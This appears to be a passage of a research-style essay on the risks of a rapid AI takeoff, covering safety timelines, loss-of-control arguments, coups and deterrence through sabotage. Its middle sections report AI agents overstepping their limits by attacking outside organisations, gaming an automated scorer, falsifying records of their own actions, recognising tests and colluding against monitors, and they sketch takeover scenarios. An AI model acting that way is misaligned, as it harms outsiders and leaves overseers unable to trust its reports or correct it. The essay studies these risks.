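| 10 times | 2.8 | 1.09 | 5 |
| 20 times | 4.8 | 1.19 | 10 |

As with the research project in the previous section, the slow part limits the overall speed. Even if AI did 80% of the safety work instantly, the other 20% would take long enough for capability research to make two years of progress at the tenfold pace. Capability research has slow steps too, such as long training runs, but the tenfold figure already accounts for them. The example therefore assumes that safety work has more steps that AI can't speed up. If delays limited both kinds of research equally, both would speed up by the same amount.

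Safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities. Developers can quickly test a new algorithm, but they can't so easily test whether a model is trustworthy, because the model may hide its misbehaviour. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why capabilities might advance faster than safeguards. Nobody yet knows, they add, whether AI raises productivity more in safety teams or in other teams, so the 80% and the 99% are both guesses. They recommend that companies start measuring the difference.

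A faster transition would leave less time for safety work, even if AI did all of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI before it is replaced. A company could make up for this by giving them more computing power. Suppose it normally uses 10% of its computing power for safety. At double speed, it would need 20% to get the same amount of safety work from each model. At ten times the speed, it would need 100%, leaving nothing for developing the next model. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Daniel Kokotajlo says the alignment problem is probably solvable, but not in three months.

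### Bigger jumps and fewer warnings

Developers learn a lot about AI risks by watching weaker systems go wrong. Ord worries that automated research would take away this opportunity by making each release a much larger jump. If a company releases a model every six months, each one is now half a year's progress ahead of the last. If research went ten times faster, each would be ahead by five years of progress at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the best language models as going from barely coherent in 2019 to answering questions fluently in early 2023. That took under five years, so a single release could bring a bigger change.

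The company could keep the jumps small by releasing models ten times as often, but it would have only about 18 days to study each one. That might be long enough to find a model that fails an obvious safety test, but not to find out how a model affects people who rely on it for months, or whether criminals gradually learn to get round its safeguards.

Investigating failures also takes time. In July 2026, OpenAI published its first account of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research published theirs in August. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, ten months' worth of progress at the current pace would happen during a one-month investigation, and the findings might concern models the company had already replaced.

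People outside the company might get even less warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that an acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before the new systems have much effect on the economy. Companies currently have a commercial reason to release their best models, but Tom Davidson told Transformer that this could change once those models drive most of a company's research, because keeping them secret would protect its lead.

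Missing a warning matters more for safety than for capabilities, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and have time to respond. In a podcast interview that Reed summarised, the guest says that when an experiment produces a weak model, its developers notice and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

None of this makes large jumps inevitable. A company with very fast research could still stop at intermediate stages and test each one thoroughly. But that would slow it down, and a company with rivals close behind might not want to.

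### Institutions with fixed schedules

Fixed procedures delayed governments during the COVID pandemic even though they were trying to move quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this rule may help explain why the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If AI were advancing ten times faster, the 15-day notice period alone would see as much progress as five months do at the current pace.

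Some delays are useful. *Against racing to AGI* argues that good legislation needs debate among politicians and the wider public, and that culture also takes time to adjust to a new technology. A race makes debate harder because companies that fear their rivals will copy them have a reason to keep their research secret, and people can't debate developments they don't know about.

Officials could also respond too quickly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think that pressure from rapid progress might lead governments to pass badly informed laws, such as restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. The same pressure might instead focus governments' attention and produce reforms that would otherwise have taken years. Institutions can sometimes move faster than usual, as they did when COVID vaccines arrived much sooner than most earlier vaccines had. But it's hard to see how elections, court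 cases and treaty negotiations could all become ten times faster.

Governments could reduce the problem by preparing early. Chan and colleagues recommend drawing up emergency plans before an intelligence explosion starts and carrying them out as evidence of benefits or risks emerges. A law that already required a company to stop at a certain level of capability would take less time to apply than one that legislators had yet to write. But it would work only if legislators had correctly guessed which capabilities would be dangerous.

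### From a short lead to a large gap

A rapid takeoff would also turn a lead of a few months into a large difference in capability. If software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, as estimated in the previous section, a company six months ahead of its rival has software about two and a half times as efficient. If both companies advanced ten times faster but stayed six months apart, the leader's software would be about 10,000 times as efficient. Ord thinks this would make it more likely that one company or country takes all the gains, which could help it seize power or give its rivals a reason to attack first.

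*Against racing to AGI* argues that a small lead probably wouldn't be decisive. On its hypothetical scale of capability, AI at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. This is a good objection if progress is slow, but in a rapid takeoff, a rival only six months behind might be at level 15.

The same paper makes a stronger objection. It uses the history of earlier technologies to argue that military strength depends largely on having enough weapons, and that AI may not quickly make weapons easier to build. A country with excellent software would still have to manufacture its drones. Rivals might also copy the leader's technology or get it through leaks, but they would have to do so quickly to preserve the balance of power.

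A large lead could improve safety if the leader used it to slow down. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. But a company six months ahead can pause for only six months before its rival catches up, even if its software is 10,000 times as efficient as the rival's. A faster transition therefore makes a six-month lead a bigger advantage over the rival without giving safety researchers any more time.

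### Could AI speed up defence as well?

Many researchers who worry about speed also expect AI to help people cope with it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest AI tools that forecast dangerous developments, negotiate agreements between rivals, or check compliance with treaties without revealing secrets. They think a small head start could matter a great deal during rapid progress, because bringing a defensive tool forward by two months might make it ready before the threat.

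AI could also make research easier to supervise. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems doing research produce detailed records of their work, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. In some experiments, AI has also done alignment research itself. If AI could do nearly all the safety work, the result would look more like the 99% column of the table than the 80% column.

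Defensive tools can make a fast transition safe only if somebody builds them early enough and the people who need them trust and use them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to supply some useful tools quickly, but warn that it has gaps. A company has a much stronger financial reason to automate its own research than to build a system for verifying treaties. Competition could also lead it to use most of its AI labour to stay ahead.

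Better tools can't remove every delay. An AI negotiator might draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to decide whether to sign it. The case for AI-assisted defence is strong in computer security, where much of the work is digital and a program can often check whether a repair works. It is much weaker for vaccines and legislation, where people have to wait for physical results or reach an agreement.

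### Would a short transition mean less exposure?

Another argument for speed is that a short transition leaves less time for someone to misuse AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses powerful AI to cause a catastrophe before good defences exist. The total risk is about 9.6% if the transition takes ten years, compared with 1% if it takes one.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a similar argument about economic growth, based on a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, humanity can already build technologies that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens this dangerous period, so it can improve the chance of long-term survival even if it raises the risk in the near term.

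A short takeoff might also involve fewer actors. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A three-month takeoff could be over before terrorists had access to anything as good as the AI that began it.

However, some risks come from each new advance rather than from each passing year, and a fast transition still includes all the advances. Suppose there are ten advances, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers take a year over it. Together with the yearly 1% risk of misuse, the ten-year transition then has a total risk of about 18%. The one-year transition has a total risk of about 10% if hurrying doesn't make the advances any riskier, but about 27% if hurrying raises the risk of each advance to 3%. In this example, the one-year transition is safer only if the risk of each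 advance stays below about 1.9%.

The argument also assumes that the takeoff ends with good defences in place. If it ends with AI that nobody can control, getting there sooner is no benefit. Having fewer actors reduces how many people might misuse AI, but it also leaves fewer people able to stop those who have it.

Bostrom argues for moving quickly because superintelligence might greatly extend the lives of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day. He calculates that they should often accept a considerable risk for that chance, but this doesn't show that a rapid takeoff is safer. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Davidson likewise told Transformer that the period when the most extreme risks emerge is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously."

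### Would delay make a later takeoff faster?

The last argument concerns a hardware overhang, which is a stock of computing power that AI developers can't yet fully use. If researchers worked out how to build human-level AI when chips were scarce, they could run only a few copies at first. If they made the same discovery after years of chip production, they could run millions immediately, and progress might suddenly become much faster.

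Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly. He argued that an early arrival would make coordination easier and leave less of an overhang, while a slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem and adapt.

Suppose governments banned large training runs for five years while the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every year. When the ban ended, there would be 32 times as many chips. If this let a company run 32 times as many AI researchers, and λ were 0.8 in the research equation from the previous section, research would start 16 times faster than it would have without the delay.

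This argument assumes that a fast takeoff is dangerous, so it supports an earlier start but not a faster takeoff. Starting earlier helps only if the overhang is small now and would grow during a delay. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* finds this plausible, but adds that the benefits of a slower takeoff would also have to outweigh the disadvantage of having less time to prepare.

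The case for a small overhang has weakened since 2023. If OpenAI could already run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, even an early AGI would provide a huge workforce as soon as it arrived. Companies also can't easily prevent an overhang while buying as many chips as possible, an objection that *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* raises to Altman's plans for expanding chip production.

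A delay could also include limits on computing power, as in Kokotajlo's proposed slowdown, "Plan A", which would restrict the growth of computing power through tradable permits. Carlsmith still counts overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, along with concentrating power over AI in too few hands and letting authoritarian rivals gain an advantage. Limits on chips would reduce overhangs but might concentrate power further, because somebody would have to control who could use the chips.

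## How could a rapid takeoff lead to loss of human control?

People lose control of AI when they can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the systems that matter. This could happen over decades, as companies and governments handed over one decision after another. A rapid takeoff could lead there much sooner, because AI systems would be designing, testing and supervising their own replacements. The argument has six premises:

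1. AI systems do most AI research.
2. Some of those systems are misaligned, which means that they pursue something other than what their developers intend.
3. People can't reliably detect the misalignment.
4. The fault passes to later systems, and may get worse.
5. Some of the later systems can gain decisive influence over companies, governments or armed forces.
6. People can't reverse this.

Anyone who rejects one of these premises can reject the argument. People might still lose control in some other way, for example if a government gave an unreliable system command of its weapons.

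### Multiplying the premises

Joe Carlsmith made the best-known argument of this kind in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The argument concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, given that the earlier ones did.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
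|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
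| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His argument doesn't depend on AI doing AI research or on a fast takeoff. It also concerns systems deployed in the world, whereas in a rapid takeoff the most dangerous systems might never leave the company that built them.

Multiplication is correct if each probability really does assume that the earlier premises are true. It can go badly wrong if a forecaster judges each premise separately. Suppose an argument has four premises and each seems 50% likely. Multiplying them gives about 6%. But suppose that all four depend on how hard alignment is. There is a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each premise is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each is 10% likely. Each premise is still 50% likely overall, but the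 probability that all four are true is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

The true risk is then about five times what simple multiplication gives. Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, but it is hard to imagine that you have already learned three alarming things are true and then reassess the fourth accordingly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, calls the resulting underestimate the "multiple-stage fallacy".

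One premise can also make another less likely. A badly misaligned system, for example, may behave so strangely that its developers notice. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being badly misaligned, and developers would miss 50% of all faults but only 20% of cases of bad misalignment. The chance of bad misalignment that goes undetected is then 50% × 20%, or 10%. Using the 50% rate for all faults would give 25%, which is too high.

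### AI does most AI research

AI already writes most of the code at some leading AI companies, but people still choose what to investigate. Christiano (2026) notes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that OpenAI predicts it might, within 18 months, have AI that can fully automate its research. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years.

Even then, people might keep the most important decisions, and a company whose managers approve every training run hasn't completely handed over its research. But managers rely on test results and summaries to decide what to approve. If AI systems produce both, the managers may have less control than their formal authority suggests.

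A misaligned research system matters more than a misaligned assistant because developers would be relying on it to find its own faults. Suppose a chatbot tends to tell people what they want to hear. It may mislead millions of users, but its developers can study the complaints and train a better model. Now suppose the same flaw affects a system that writes the next model's training exercises, grades its answers, designs its safety tests and summarises the results. That system could reward flattery when grading, design tests that miss it and write summaries that reassure managers.

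### Some of the systems are misaligned

Companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to score as highly as possible. Christiano worries that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks, if doing so helps them score well. For years this argument was mainly theoretical, but in 2026 several companies' agents attacked real organisations during tests.

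The largest of these incidents was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Most wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

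The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few raised ethical objections, and at least one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person or otherwise reporting what was happening, but none of the agents did so.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each case, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation.

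Anthropic has since revised that explanation. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. When researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and made the evidence clearer, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" combined with recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

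The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations. The institute found 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two exercises, according to the technical paper quoted in Willison (2026), *Incident Report*. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. The legal news service Out-Law lists conditions that may have contributed. AISI had switched off some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, and nobody had explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do online.

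All these incidents happened during hacking tests, so they are a poor guide to how often AI misbehaves in ordinary work. They show that current systems will sometimes harm outsiders to complete a task, even after noting in their reasoning that they have no permission. This is enough to make the systems misaligned, but the incidents don't show that they seek power for its own sake or would keep pursuing a goal after the task ended.

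The Hugging Face agents came closest to pursuing a goal beyond their own tasks. Some risked failing their exercises to get information for other agents, and some passed their notes to agents that could run for longer. But a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this behavior. The agents also misunderstood their situation. They had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and the real scorer would have accepted them, so the elaborate effort to deceive it was unnecessary.

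A sceptic can therefore accept all the evidence and still doubt that such systems would plan a takeover. An agent that wants only a high score on its current task has no reason to care about the next generation of models. This argument weakens as companies give agents longer tasks. An agent with an hour to finish a program gains little from extra computing power or avoiding supervision, but an agent with a year to improve a company's AI could gain a lot from both.

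### People can't detect it

Automated research would produce far more material than people could read. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) considers 10,000 AI researchers that each generate 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of AI researchers grew in line with the world's computing power, the share those people could read would fall to about a millionth within four years.

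People can find common faults by reading a random sample of the records, as auditors do with invoices, but they would probably miss rare ones. If 1% of the records showed a fault, a sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if only one record in a million showed it, the same sample would have about a 0.05% chance of catching it. A careful saboteur would need to act only rarely, so companies need AI monitors that can check every record.

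When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the behaviour seen in its incidents, those that can block an action as it happens caught it reliably. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Tests before the model's release also hadn't shown misalignment this severe.

Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Lermen cites measurements of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In 29% of test records, researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised the test, although it mentioned being tested in only about 1%. When they suppressed this internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. Good test results may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests.

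Developers can still learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they act. The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small experiments. But the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so the investigators could read much of what they were planning.

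This advantage may not last. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Lermen points to research on models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. If this made models cheaper to run or more capable, an automated researcher told to improve performance might adopt it. People would then be unable to read part of the models' reasoning and would lose one of their best ways to detect misalignment, even if no one intended to hide anything.

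### The fault passes to later systems

A misaligned system could deliberately "poison" its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it, by tampering with their training. It could also pass on a fault by accident. If it scores confident answers above honest ones when grading its successor, that successor will learn to sound confident and may then grade the next model the same way.

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that traits can spread between models through data that looks harmless. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. Misaligned behaviour spread similarly, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that a company could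 reduce the risk by having unrelated models produce and check its training data.

Whether a fault grows depends on how much of it developers remove in each generation. Suppose a fault affects 1% of a system's decisions. If that share shrinks by a fifth with each generation, it falls to about 0.1% after ten generations, but if it grows by a fifth, it reaches about 6%. A small difference in how well developers correct faults could therefore have a large effect after many generations, and a rapid takeoff could fit many generations into a short time.

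Some faults have so far become less common in newer models. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally become less common across its released models, and that extra alignment training reduced it. But people directed this correction, and they knew what to look for because the fault had already caused a public incident.

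Fixing one weakness in a company's systems doesn't remove AI agents' tendency to exploit such weaknesses. In early July, OpenAI was dealing with a flaw that had let agents gain administrator access to an internal software store. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which also erased the messages agents had been leaving there for one another. By 8 July, agents in a new set of exercises were leaving messages in the new copy.

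A misaligned system trying to pass its aims on to its successors would also face an alignment problem, because it would have to give a more capable system particular aims, which human researchers can't yet do reliably. Ordinary flaws can spread without any such plan, but a deliberate conspiracy across generations would be much harder. An AI that did solve the problem could use the solution for its own aims before people could use it for theirs.

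### The systems gain decisive influence

An AI system could take control without building robots or defeating an army, because people might give it most of what it needs before it acts openly. Suppose a group of agents secretly keeps running inside an AI company and interferes with the monitoring that might expose it. The company sees nothing wrong, so it keeps buying chips and training better models. Those models hide the group better and take over more of the company's work, while governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems.

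Christiano thinks the research loop could produce superintelligence quickly. He writes that if the feedback is strong enough, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer. Superior intelligence might not bring decisive power, however. AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people supply for now. Plans also fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

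The agents in the 2026 incidents had far less power than this. The Hugging Face agents spread through the company's systems and obtained private data, but many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Most stopped running early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. However, the takeover described above would start in an AI company's internal systems, and OpenAI has said that its agents also compromised its own infrastructure and that this continued after 13 July.

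Other AI systems might stop a misaligned one. If an attacker and a defender are equally capable and the defender has more computing power, the attacker should usually lose. But this defence works only if the attacker and defender don't share a fault. During the main part of the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in. Nearly all of them were copies of a single research model. If a company uses copies of one model as both researchers and guards, the guards may join an attack by the researchers.

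### People can't reverse it

Today, a developer that finds a fault in a model can return to an earlier version, retrain the current one or stop using it. Lermen argues that with a strongly superhuman, misaligned system, the developer might be unable to do any of these things, because the system could misrepresent its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

A government could stop an AI system by cutting off its data centre's electricity, which is a good safeguard against one that misbehaves obviously and early. But officials would need to know that something was wrong and agree to act before the system had copied itself elsewhere. Shutting it down could also do enormous harm if hospitals, banks and the army depended on it.

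Returning to an earlier model would also get harder once AI did the research. Suppose a fault enters in the third generation of automated systems and people discover it in the seventh. The company would have to go back to the second generation and discard the five after it, along with any training data, tests and monitoring tools that those five had written. To know how far back to go, it would have to trace the fault to the third generation, possibly using records that the faulty systems had kept.

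### Could AI do the alignment research?

The main counterargument is that AI would also speed up alignment research. A company with millions of automated researchers could assign many of them to find faults, design better training and check each new model. Each generation of models would then help to align the next.

There is already some evidence for this. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 Anthropic experiment in which AI agents found better solutions to an alignment research problem than human experts had. The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. Researchers usually study it using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can score each method by how well the stronger model performs.

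The agents could use the score to try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. Nobody would have the answers needed to score a superhuman model this way. Suppose two training methods produce models that answer every checkable question correctly, but one model is always honest and the other lies when nobody could catch it. Both would get the same score. Lermen adds that alignment includes conceptual questions with no obvious score, such as how a system should behave when the people in charge give it conflicting instructions.

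People can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced. A student can follow a proof that took a mathematician years to find, and people might be able to check alignment research in the same way. But this depends on reviewers being more likely to accept good arguments than bad ones. Suppose half of proposed alignment methods are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. About 69% of the accepted methods will then be sound. If AI systems get better at making unsound methods look convincing, so that reviewers accept 80% of them, the share falls to about 53%, little better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

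The investigation of the Hugging Face incident ran into this problem. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. They say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI.

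AI will probably help most with the parts of alignment that people can check, such as finding examples of bad behaviour, repeating experiments and looking for software flaws. A company could also compare the work of unrelated models, or plant known faults to see whether its AI reviewers find them. These methods could greatly improve safety work, but they would be less reliable at catching a fault that all the models shared and nobody had thought to plant.

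### Extinction by default or repeated correction?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different sets of goals could produce that behaviour. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but whose human descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to differ from what it was trained for in similarly surprising ways, and they argue that a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive and would need the resources they live on.

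They accept that developers can correct weaker systems. But they argue that correction has to work on the first system capable of taking over, and that developers can't safely practise on such a system. Methods that worked before might fail because the new system understands its situation better or has options that earlier systems lacked.

Paul Christiano long held a more hopeful view. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people may have only one chance to avoid an irreversible failure, but can still learn from earlier, smaller failures. Researchers could study deception in weak models, test remedies and use AI to improve those remedies before any system could take over. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would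 make it safe.

In September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates not based on a precise model. His two main reasons were that automated research could soon cause a very rapid acceleration, and that the recent incidents suggested the danger from training agents to maximise reward was no longer just theoretical.

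Christiano sounded more alarmed in a November lecture. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misalignment will disrupt people's normal lives within a year. The 20% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4%, because it includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement. He also said that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would make the chance of an AI takeover something like a coin flip. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that recent events are roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad.

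Christiano is now closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than his 15% estimate might suggest. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. His estimate is low partly because superintelligence may not arrive within three years. For illustration, if he thought it had a 30% chance of arriving by then, and all the risk came from that case, his estimate would imply a 50% chance of losing control once it arrived. But he believes companies could still reduce the risk a lot by improving their safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down where necessary.

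The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can find and repair faults before those faults reach a system that could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think success with weaker systems gives little reason to expect success with that one. People who expect repeated correction to work think enough of the lessons will carry over, provided there is time to apply them. The fall from about 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation is modest evidence for the second view, although the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. A more informative test would measure whether repairs still work in situations the developers hadn't anticipated, and on models that are better at recognising tests.

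## What else could go catastrophically wrong?

If AI systems reliably did what their operators wanted, people would be much less likely to lose control of them. But the same systems would obey an operator who wanted to overthrow a government, cripple a rival country or start a pandemic. People could also lose their influence over the future without any person or machine intending it. Better alignment wouldn't prevent these disasters on its own, and it would make some of them easier to cause.

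### Seizure of power by a small group

Even a dictator needs thousands of people to carry out orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence restrains governments. If a government mistreats the population that its soldiers and police come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse an order. AI would weaken these restraints by doing the work of soldiers, police and officials. A government whose drones patrol the streets and whose software runs the ministries needs cooperation only from the people who control those systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025).

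A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If a coup depends on 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the remaining ten all go along about 60% of the time. (This treats the officers' decisions as independent. In reality they watch one another, so one refusal can lead to many.)

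The plotters might be a head of government and a few advisers, or a handful of people at an AI company. Chan and colleagues point out that courts, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think the rest. They worry that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. A rapid takeoff would make this easier, because a small group might for a few months have AI far beyond anything the courts or the army had. In a slower takeoff, other people would probably have similar systems by the time the group was ready to act.

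However, persuasion and hacking aren't enough to hold a capital city. Armies take years to replace equipment, so a three-month takeoff would be over before any large army had replaced its infantry with robots, and the plotters would still need human soldiers. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden coup during the takeoff, but it applies much less to the years that follow, because a government that had spent a decade automating its forces might be able to cancel elections in a week.

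Human soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and developers could try to make AI soldiers and other AI systems do the same. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require their AI systems to follow the law and could publish how those systems are supposed to behave. But these measures would work only if nobody could secretly retrain the systems or give them a hidden loyalty to one person.

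A coup carried out with AI could also end with humans losing control of the AI. A commenter on the online post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check.

A coup in one country would usually be a recoverable disaster. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army rebelled, the population revolted or a foreign power invaded. AI could prevent most rebellions and revolts, but foreign powers would remain a threat unless the regime controlled the whole world. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely, humanity would technically keep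 its potential while losing most of the expected value of its future. The usual definition of existential catastrophe can miss this case.

### War over a decisive lead

A country might attack a rival's AI project before anyone knew whether the project would succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a country is in danger when a rival is close to superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. AI might, for example, locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to strike back. Leaders who expect this may prefer to act while they still can. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme for a similar reason.

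Suppose a government is deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project. It thinks that falling permanently behind would be five times as bad as a limited war, so it rates the harm of the two outcomes as 100 and 20. An attack would start a limited war and have a 70% chance of stopping the project. If p is the probability that the project would otherwise produce a decisive lead, the expected harm from waiting is 100p. The expected harm from attacking is 20 + 30p, because the attack fails 30% of the time. Attacking looks better once p exceeds about 29%. If the rival could easily rebuild, and the attack had only a 30% chance of working, p would have to exceed about 67%. The decision depends on what the government believes about p, so a false rumour of a breakthrough could also start a war.

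Hendrycks and colleagues think the same fear could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have little reason to try. The rivals would begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself.

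This works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that spies and hackers could still get in. They want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences so that each superpower could still retaliate against the other. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack, and allowing inspections so that no one attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

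*Against racing to AGI* objects that better security and surveillance might make sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A rapid takeoff makes the problem worse, because spies who needed four months to discover a project and prepare to sabotage it would be too late to stop a three-month takeoff. Rivals who foresaw this would have to strike earlier and on weaker evidence. They might have little evidence at all, because a software-driven takeoff could happen inside existing data centres, with no new construction for satellites to photograph.

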